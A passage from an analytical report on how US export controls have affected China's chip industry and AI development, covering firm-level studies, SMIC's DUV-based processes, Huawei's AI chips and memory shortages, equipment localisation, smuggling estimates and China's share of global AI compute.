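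Listed firms thus seem to shrink without going bankrupt, but the sample makes that result likely. Of 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, only 149 had published enough accounts for the analysis, and each had to keep reporting for at least three years after its listing, so the sample excludes any firm that collapsed sooner. The revenue figure, by contrast, may overstate the owners' losses, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether owners moved business to new companies that BIS had not listed.

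Even so, these losses are far larger than those from the 2007 rule, which reduced importers' sales by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. A listed firm loses access to more kinds of goods, and it may also lose customers who see the listing as a warning. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing, but assets in those two industries did not change significantly. The study suggests that state support may have protected some firms.

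### Where the orders went

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, uses commercial data on which companies sell to which. Chinese companies restricted by the United States lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at firms outside the United States that already sold to the restricted companies, most clearly at those in countries allied with the United States. ASML's sales to Chinese firms before the Dutch restrictions are one example.

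In the 2007 study, by contrast, purchases from other countries did not rise. This may be because BIS reviewers were less likely to keep a product on the list if other countries could supply it. Neither study measures quality, so a company that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one shows no change in its number of suppliers, even if the new parts are worse.

The American companies did not find new customers so easily. Crosignani and colleagues follow 156 of them. In the 20 days after the government restricted a Chinese customer, their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what the market would predict. That comes to $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue then fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar exporters. They also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because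 they feared those customers would resell the goods. In the following three years, they did not make up the loss in the United States or in allied countries.

### Whether American research suffered

Lost revenue does not necessarily mean less innovation. The companies in the New York study did not significantly reduce their investment in plant and equipment. Andreas Schumacher's 2024 CSIS study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

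By contrast, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) of Peking University report in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they mark as very preliminary, that American suppliers of listed Chinese firms produced less valuable patents, which other inventors cited less often. Both findings could be right, because a leading chip company in a growing market can replace a lost Chinese customer more easily than a supplier that depended on one. Schumacher's result also does not show whether the 30 companies would have spent even more on research without the controls.

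Forecasts of much greater harm assume a much wider break in trade. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether. Present controls leave most ordinary chips on sale. Long writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which favours keeping chip controls to a minimum. In Long's model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion of sales and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. The captive market that Huang warns of would therefore account for a small part of the American loss, at least in the first year.

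### How a firm can shrink and invent more

Liu, Ruan and Zheng also find that Chinese firms on the Entity List increased their research spending and patent applications. A firm can spend more on research even when its revenue falls by 58%, because research is usually a small part of its budget. If a firm with sales of 100 and a research budget of 5 lost 58% of its sales and raised its research spending by 49%, it would have sales of 42 and a research budget of about 7.5, or 18% of sales instead of 5%. The 58% and 49% figures come from different controls and different firms, so the example shows only that both changes can happen together.

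The two effects also occur at different times. Within months of losing a component, a firm has a worse product or fewer units to sell, while a replacement takes years to develop. Albertson and colleagues find that listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. They suspect that new patents explain the recovery.

Suppliers have a simpler reason to invent, because they gain customers who used to buy American goods and now need close substitutes. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that investors expected this, since Chinese suppliers' share prices rose when BIS listed one of their customers.

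Much of the additional research therefore goes into recreating things that Chinese firms used to buy. This work counts as innovation in the statistics, but for the firm it is an extra cost, and it occupies engineers who could have worked on something new. A rise in research spending thus fits both the critics' prediction that the controls would lead to an independent industry and the supporters' prediction that they would raise a rival's costs. Which side is right depends on what the research eventually produces, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents of 2007 to 2013 led to lasting gains in productivity.

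### When China was the supplier

The best evidence on a product with highly concentrated supply comes from 2010, when China tightened its limits on rare earth exports during a territorial dispute with Japan. Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, electronics and catalysts, and China was then almost the only seller of most of them. Prices outside China rose to 10 to 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

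*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compares industries by how much they needed rare earths and how easily they could replace them. Outside China, the more exposed industries filed many more patents for ways to use less of the metals or none at all. NDTV, reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the increase in the most exposed industries' stock of such patents at 7.4%. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average also increased its annual export growth by 0.35 percentage points relative to other industries in the same country. Similar industries in China, which had plenty of rare earths, saw no such gain.

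The explanation depends on how hard the metals are to replace. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when a manufacturer cannot easily switch to other inputs. In the study's model, when the price of rare earths rises relative to labour, spending on them changes as follows:

change in spending on rare earths relative to labour = (change in relative price)^(1 − σ)

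If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2 and a metal's price rises tenfold, manufacturers switch to other inputs, and spending on the metal relative to those inputs falls to a tenth of its former level. If σ is 0.5, they cannot switch as easily, and relative spending rises to about 3.2 times its former level. An invention that lets them use less of the metal is then worth much more. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ was well below 1 in many industries, so the products with the fewest substitutes attracted the strongest efforts to use less of them.

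Buyers responded to the rare earth limits largely by using less of the metals. China still does about 90% of the world's rare earth processing, and it restricted exports of several of the metals again in 2025. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against controls on AI chips, which are also hard to replace. If AI chips follow the same pattern, Chinese developers will find ways to get more from each chip before Chinese fabs match TSMC.

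### From lathes to AI chips

These studies cannot settle whether controls lead China to make more or fewer advanced chips, because none measures how much of a restricted product Chinese firms went on to make, or how good it was. They measure patents and spending, which show effort, but a firm can patent an idea without having a working production line. Patent counts are a weak guide even to who leads in research. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that China has overtaken the United States in the number of AI patents granted each year, but that Chinese inventors rely more heavily on American work.

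Comparing firms also cannot measure a control's national effect. If an affected company hires engineers away from other Chinese companies, its patents rise and theirs may fall. Difference-in-differences would count both changes as a positive effect of the control, even if China as a whole gained nothing.

Chinese government support for industry also grew over the same years. From 2008, China taxed companies at a lower rate if they qualified as high-tech, partly through their patents and research spending. Liu and colleagues compare firms in the same county and year, which removes the effect of local subsidies that every firm received, but not of national support for particular industries. For the recent controls, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes massive public investment and rules that make government bodies buy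 Chinese products. Some of that money is a response to the controls and so counts as one of their effects. The rest would have been spent anyway, and no study has yet separated the two.

China's move towards self-reliance also began long before the current controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matches scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers. The share of those phrases that appeared in papers from China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. Simply comparing Chinese patents before and after 2022 would attribute part of this older trend to the controls.

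The largest difference between the 2007 controls and the later restrictions on chipmaking is the goods they cover. In 2007, firms in several countries, including China, already made lathes, bearings and optical fibre, so Liu and colleagues could study more than a thousand Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers had to improve products they already knew how to make. When the United States began to restrict chipmaking, no Chinese company was selling anything like ASML's EUV machine, which had taken about three decades to develop. The 2007 results are therefore a better guide to cleaning tools, materials and older chips than to EUV lithography.

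Two studies suggest that responses vary in this way. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined cross-border patent applications from 2015 to 2020. They found that tensions between China and the United States reduced knowledge flows in only a limited number of fields, and that fields where American strength was more concentrated were more likely to be affected. An average over many products can therefore hide large effects on a few.

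The other study, by Han, Jiang and Mei, uses patent citations to identify upstream fields, meaning those that other fields build on. According to Liu, Ruan and Zheng's summary of the results, American sanctions on upstream fields reduced innovation, productivity and profits at Chinese firms, while sanctions on downstream fields increased all three. Chipmaking tools are upstream of chips in the ordinary sense. If patent citations also place them upstream, the finding supports CSET's old proposal to withhold the tools and sell the chips.

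## What China has built since the 2022 controls

By late 2026, Chinese factories have produced enough chips and machines to judge China's progress by output rather than by patents and research budgets. That progress varies widely between parts of the industry. Chinese toolmakers now supply more than 40% of the etching and deposition tools that fabs in China buy. But no Chinese fab has a working EUV machine, and Chinese AI chips need a kind of memory that no Chinese company is known to make in volume.

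### SMIC's best process

SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2022. The third version of that process, N+3, reached the market in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner took the chip apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis and calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a 2020 process that uses some EUV (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 is still considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

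Huawei had denser chips in 2020 than SMIC's N+3 process makes. It was then one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, until American rules cut off the supply. N+3 also compares worse on power efficiency than on density. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on one watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

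Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in October that China still depends on DUV lithography, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei's answer, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across several pieces of silicon and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires between transistors. Huawei is aiming for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but that figure counts the transistors in every layer of the stack. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million by the same method.

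### Printing narrow lines with a long wavelength

The closest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

smallest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, the smallest spacing is about 80 nanometres. The closest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre.

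To get there, a fab uses the lines it can print as guides for finer ones. The method works as follows for N+3's transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current:

1. The fab prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the guide lines, which leaves two thin lines for every original, 64 nanometres apart.
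4. It repeats the coating and etching with these as the guides and ends up with lines 32 nanometres apart.

The result is long parallel lines, which the fab must cut into circuit shapes with further exposures. Each cut must align with the pattern beneath it to within a few nanometres. An EUV machine can print lines this close in a single exposure. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC quadruples the lines in N+3's lowest wiring layer, where TSMC's N6 needs only doubling.

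The extra steps raise the cost of a wafer because the fab buys more masks, runs more etching and deposition, and occupies its scarce lithography machines for longer. They also lower the yield, since every step can add a defect or a misalignment. A simple model gives the share of working chips as:

yield = e^(−chip area × fatal defects per unit of area)

A process can be good enough for phone chips but poor for AI processors, because defects reduce the yield of larger chips more. Suppose, using invented defect rates, that an EUV process leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and the longer DUV process leaves 0.2. The yield falls from 87% to 76% for a phone chip of 1.4 square centimetres, and from 55% to 30% for an AI processor of 6 square centimetres. If the DUV wafer also costs 40% more, each working phone chip costs 1.6 times as much as with EUV, and each working AI processor about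 2.5 times as much.

The 30% yield happens to match a Mizuho Securities analyst's estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which TechNode (2025) reported that May. SMIC has probably improved since then. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that Chinese firms can also get reasonable yields by making smaller pieces and joining them in advanced packaging. In the example, a 3-square-centimetre piece has a 55% yield even with the higher defect rate, and the fab can discard bad pieces before assembly. The 910C already joins two pieces of silicon, though packaging adds cost and further losses.

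Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could get close to the transistor density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process with one more generation of DUV lithography. They expect that step to be harder than the last one because several more layers would need quadruple patterning.

### Huawei's processors and the missing memory

The Ascend 910C performs up to 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about four-fifths of what Nvidia's H100 offered three years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's newer 950DT has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that can deliver 4 terabytes a second, which is between the memory speeds of Nvidia's 2022 and 2024 chips. The gap in arithmetic has become much wider. An analysts' estimate posted on the industry forum SemiWiki gives the Ascend 950 about 6% of the processing capability of Nvidia's VR200, from the generation after Blackwell, which agrees with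 the seventeenfold gap Feith forecast for 2027. At the doubling time of 1.43 years used earlier, that gap equals almost six years of progress. However, that rate describes 16-bit arithmetic, and newer chips get much of their speed from using shorter numbers.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. It planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, taking into account both the speed and number of chips.

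Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, at most 20,000 wafers a month go to Ascend chips. Even at a yield of 30%, with room for 60 large processor dies on each wafer, that would provide 4.3 million working dies a year. Each 910C uses two, so this is enough for more than two million 910Cs, over three times the planned output. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI therefore both think memory is the tighter limit.

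Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, instead blame a shortage of manufacturing capacity. Both explanations can be right for different companies. Huawei has a strong claim on SMIC's production lines, while smaller designers compete with one another and with phone chips for the rest. Cambricon, the second-largest Chinese supplier, needs both SMIC's capacity and scarce memory to meet its target of 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The shortage may ease, because the Chinese government has told SMIC to license its two newest processes to the Hua Hong group. Such licensing would also make controls that name SMIC less effective.

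Memory will take longer because each HBM stack has thousands of tiny vertical connections, and a single bad chip or connection can ruin the stack. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without saying who made it. The HBM could come from a small Chinese production line, from foreign memory chips that a Chinese firm stacks, or from both.

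Chinese firms do much better in ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT chips in some of Huawei's newest phones. Their density was close to that of a generation other makers introduced in 2019. CXMT has since announced mass production of its next generation, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. These chips could eventually go into HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to narrow the memory gap by 2030, after which China's weaker processors would become the main limit.

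### Etching tools, scanners and an EUV prototype

According to Chinese industry figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, domestic suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was more than 40% in etching and in deposition and 25% in measurement tools, but only 18% in lithography. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, earned 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020.

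Most of these tools go to older nodes. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and two other leading companies jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Chinese chip-design software is stronger, at least for Huawei, which has released several phone processors since losing access to the main American programs.

Lithography is the weakest part of what China has built. In July a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, began to produce immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The report relies on one unnamed person and on earlier reporting by The Information. ASML delivers about 130 immersion DUV machines in a typical year. The Financial Times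 compared the Chinese design to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published figures for the Chinese machine's speed or its accuracy in aligning one layer of a chip with the next. SMIC's multiple patterning depends on that accuracy.

Many of the machine's parts come from Japan, and delays in getting them have limited output. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the main model uses lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The same report describes Huawei as the project's coordinator. Huawei invests in the suppliers and persuades fabs to try their tools, a role nobody had filled before.

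EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts that source three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts, so with everything else equal, the Chinese source would take about 40 times as long to expose a wafer. Specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. They suspect that some of the announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington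 that its controls are pointless.

### The lag by layer

The table measures the lag by first deliveries, as the CIA did for Soviet computers. The foreign equivalents are approximate.

| Layer | Best Chinese product | Comparable foreign product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic process | SMIC N+3, 2025 | TSMC N6, 2020 | About 5 years |
| AI processor | Huawei Ascend 910C, 2025 | Nvidia H100, 2022 | At least 3 years |
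| Ordinary memory | CXMT's fourth generation, 2025 | Samsung's equivalent, 2019 | About 6 years |
| HBM | No known maker in volume, late 2026 | SK hynix HBM3, 2022 | More than 4 years and growing |
| Etching and deposition tools | Wide range for older nodes | Several foreign suppliers | No reliable figure |
| Immersion DUV machine | Aishengna, 2026 | ASML NXT:1950i, 2008 | About 18 years |
| EUV machine in production | Government target 2028; 2030 more likely | ASML, 2019 | At least 9–11 years |

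As with the Soviet Union, these dates don't account for production volume. The three-year lag in processors understates the gap, because Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China's lag in processors is shorter than its lag in the machines that make them only because SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML equipment.

### What comes from stockpiles

Some of China's recent output comes from things that Chinese firms bought abroad before a control took effect, or obtained in spite of one. The most visible example is the roughly two million dies, or finished pieces of silicon, that TSMC made for Huawei's shell companies. If all of them worked, they would be enough for about a million 910Cs, more than a year's output. Every chip made from these dies counts as a Huawei product, but it is little evidence of what SMIC can do.

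Stockpiled memory works in the same way. Wccftech, summarising SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China before the United States restricted such sales in December 2024. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.4 million of them before running out. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's includes chips made with this foreign memory, some smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. Epoch expects Huawei to stay at around 1% through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made HBM. By those figures, Chinese HBM could support only about a quarter of what Huawei may produce in 2026.

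Imported machines are a stockpile that a fab does not use up. Chinese companies spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, much of it ahead of expected restrictions. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and is expected to fall to 20% in 2026. The machines already in China can keep making 7-nanometre chips for years if somebody maintains them, so the servicing ban in the MATCH Act could reduce Chinese output more than another ban on new sales.

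Stockpiling also distorts the figures for domestic substitution. Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases falls when fabs rush to buy foreign tools and rises when they stop. If Chinese toolmakers had a quarter of the $49.5 billion market in 2024 and sold the same amount in 2025, while fabs bought a hypothetical $10 billion less from abroad, the domestic share would have risen from 25% to 31% without any increase in Chinese sales. Sales at companies such as Naura grew strongly, so the substitution is real, but the rise from 25% to 35% in a single year probably overstates it.

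### A larger share of a short supply

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market vary widely. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS cite a TrendForce projection of 50% in 2026, which may already be too low. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, wrote in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports the 90% estimate from other analysts.

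A supplier's share can rise because it sells more or because its competitors sell less. If a country buys one million domestic chips and three million imported ones in one year, then 1.3 million of each the next, the domestic share doubles from 25% to 50% while the total falls by 35%. If the imported chips are faster than the domestic ones, the total computing power purchased falls by even more. American controls and China's own restrictions on Nvidia purchases both raise the domestic share by reducing imports.

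Prices suggest that supply is short. In September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months before, and Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. According to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and its profit had nearly tripled in a year.

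The shortage supports the view that production rather than demand limits Huawei's sales, which was the reply to Huang's captive-market argument. But SMIC's profits also show how a protected market pays for the next stage. Its revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $13 billion, well under the $30 billion that Gargini thought a company needed to stay at the leading edge, so SMIC still depends on the state for the difference.

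### When the drive for self-reliance began

Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China would have tried to replace foreign chip technology whatever the United States did. A 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A September 2015 roadmap, published two and a half years before the ZTE ban, set targets for each kind of equipment, including a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. China's main chip investment fund bought into the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

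Allen also collected the research spending of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. It grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the Chinese government and its firms were already spending about as much as they could use, and that the new rules made foreign parts and advice harder to get. Allen acknowledges that stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, since fabs rushing to buy foreign tools had less need of Chinese ones for a while. The data also leave out Huawei's toolmaking businesses, which publish no accounts.

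Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the ambition is old, but argue that it achieved little until the controls gave customers a reason to cooperate. Despite state support from 2014, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, because fabs preferred foreign machines that worked better. China also missed its target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025, reaching about 30%. A subsidy can pay for a prototype, but the toolmaker then needs a fab to run it on real wafers, find its faults and send it back for improvement. Fab managers had little reason to take that risk until the controls threatened their access to foreign suppliers such as ASML and Applied Materials.

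The memory maker YMTC appears to support both arguments. In 2019 it assigned more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, which Allen takes as evidence that such efforts did not need a control to prompt them. But the campaign came after the controls of 2018, though before those of 2022, and YMTC was afraid of being the next target after ZTE and Huawei. The campaign is therefore better evidence that a control on one company can change the behaviour of others.

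Allen also cites an analysis by the broker Bernstein, which found that China's progress depended mainly on how complex each part of the industry was. China was ahead of its 2015 targets in chip design and manufacturing and behind in equipment and materials. But Washington aimed its strictest controls at the most complex equipment, which weakens the evidence that complexity was the main cause. Slow progress there could be due to complexity, the controls or both.

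Claims that China has beaten its equipment target also need checking against the 2015 roadmap, which called for Chinese suppliers to provide 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes. The 35% they provided in 2025 covers tools for every node and consists mostly of older types. Since late 2025, Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so any further rise in the share will partly reflect compliance with that rule. It is unclear whether Beijing would have imposed the rule without the American controls.

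The effect of the controls therefore probably differs by type of chip-making tool. In etching, deposition and cleaning, China already had capable firms that lacked customers, and the controls almost certainly helped them grow faster. This fits what happened after the 2007 export rule, when patenting rose among Chinese suppliers that already knew how to make the goods. Progress in lithography has not sped up in the same way. China's immersion DUV machine arrived at least a year after the roadmap's deadline, and the earliest realistic date for an EUV machine is the one planners chose in 2015.

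For advanced chips as a whole, the controls have so far hurt China more than they have helped it. In 2019 SMIC had an EUV machine on order, and American pressure on the Dutch government stopped the delivery. Without the controls, SMIC would probably have that machine and others, and Huawei could still buy from TSMC. But Huawei would have been a less committed customer for SMIC, since it turned to SMIC only after losing TSMC. Chinese fabs may therefore make more 7-nanometre chips today than they would have under free trade, even though Chinese companies can obtain far fewer advanced chips in total.

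Relaxing the controls now would probably not reverse the shift to Chinese suppliers. Allen thinks no American policy could persuade China to give up on replacing foreign tools, and Beijing's resistance to the H200 supports his view. A fab that has spent years getting a Chinese etching tool to work has little reason to switch back to a supplier that a foreign government could cut off again.

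## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese companies can buy far fewer advanced chips than they could without the controls, yet their best models trail the best American ones by only months. The main reasons seem to be that Chinese developers get much more compute than the rules intend and that even a large gap in compute produces a fairly short delay.

### China's share of the world's compute

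Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which equal only about 224,000 H100s. This measure undervalues the H20 for running finished models, which depends more on memory.

The newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips going through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, because so many of its chips are weaker models. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute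 rose to 78%.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk counts all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips rented in data centres abroad, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million. Without the rented chips, its estimate is 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to the customs estimate.

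ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The two estimates were almost the same, although ChinaTalk is confident of the result only to within a factor of ten.

### Where the compute came from

ChinaTalk's count divides China's compute into four sources. The ranges are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

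| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |

Most of the legal imports are chips that Nvidia designed to stay below the American thresholds. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, for about a year until BIS changed its thresholds. These two chips make up a third of the total, or about 155,000 H100-equivalents.

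Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false or exaggerated reports, then scales them up for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

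Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of China's training compute in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024.

Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026 and estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each.

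Two countries' trade records can differ without any smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them. The customs category that includes AI servers also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers in question were AI servers because the average price was $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers are unlikely at that price, but the price doesn't show which chips were inside.

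Rented compute is the largest source and the hardest to measure. Until the rule of November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American law. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish what their Chinese customers use. At the upper end, Chinese companies would be using nearly half of the world's AI compute, which is hard to reconcile with their complaints of shortage.

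Chinese developers can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending signals over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it matters little how far away the engineers are. The US government says that the Beijing developer Moonshot used foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

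### A lead of six to nine months

A lead in months usually means how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's performance on a set of tests. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more, and says American models are clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

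The gap looks smaller when people judge the answers. In Arena, a public ranking, users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and their votes produce chess-style ratings. According to Futurism's report on Stanford's AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. If the top rating is about 1,500, that is a lead of about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Most users ask fairly ordinary questions, so Arena can miss differences that matter in research or engineering.

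Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closest to the American frontier. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, writes that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index at launch, behind two American systems. Ferreira reports that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of which it had bought and some rented abroad. Critics of the controls could reasonably cite K3 as evidence that they have failed, but if Ferreira is right, K3 shows that the controls leaked and is little evidence of how well a Chinese developer could do without the restricted chips.

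### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot's search for more Nvidia chips suggests that it cannot easily manage with Chinese ones. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted more Blackwell chips to train its next model, which would be much larger than K3. In early November it was looking for Nvidia capacity at European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

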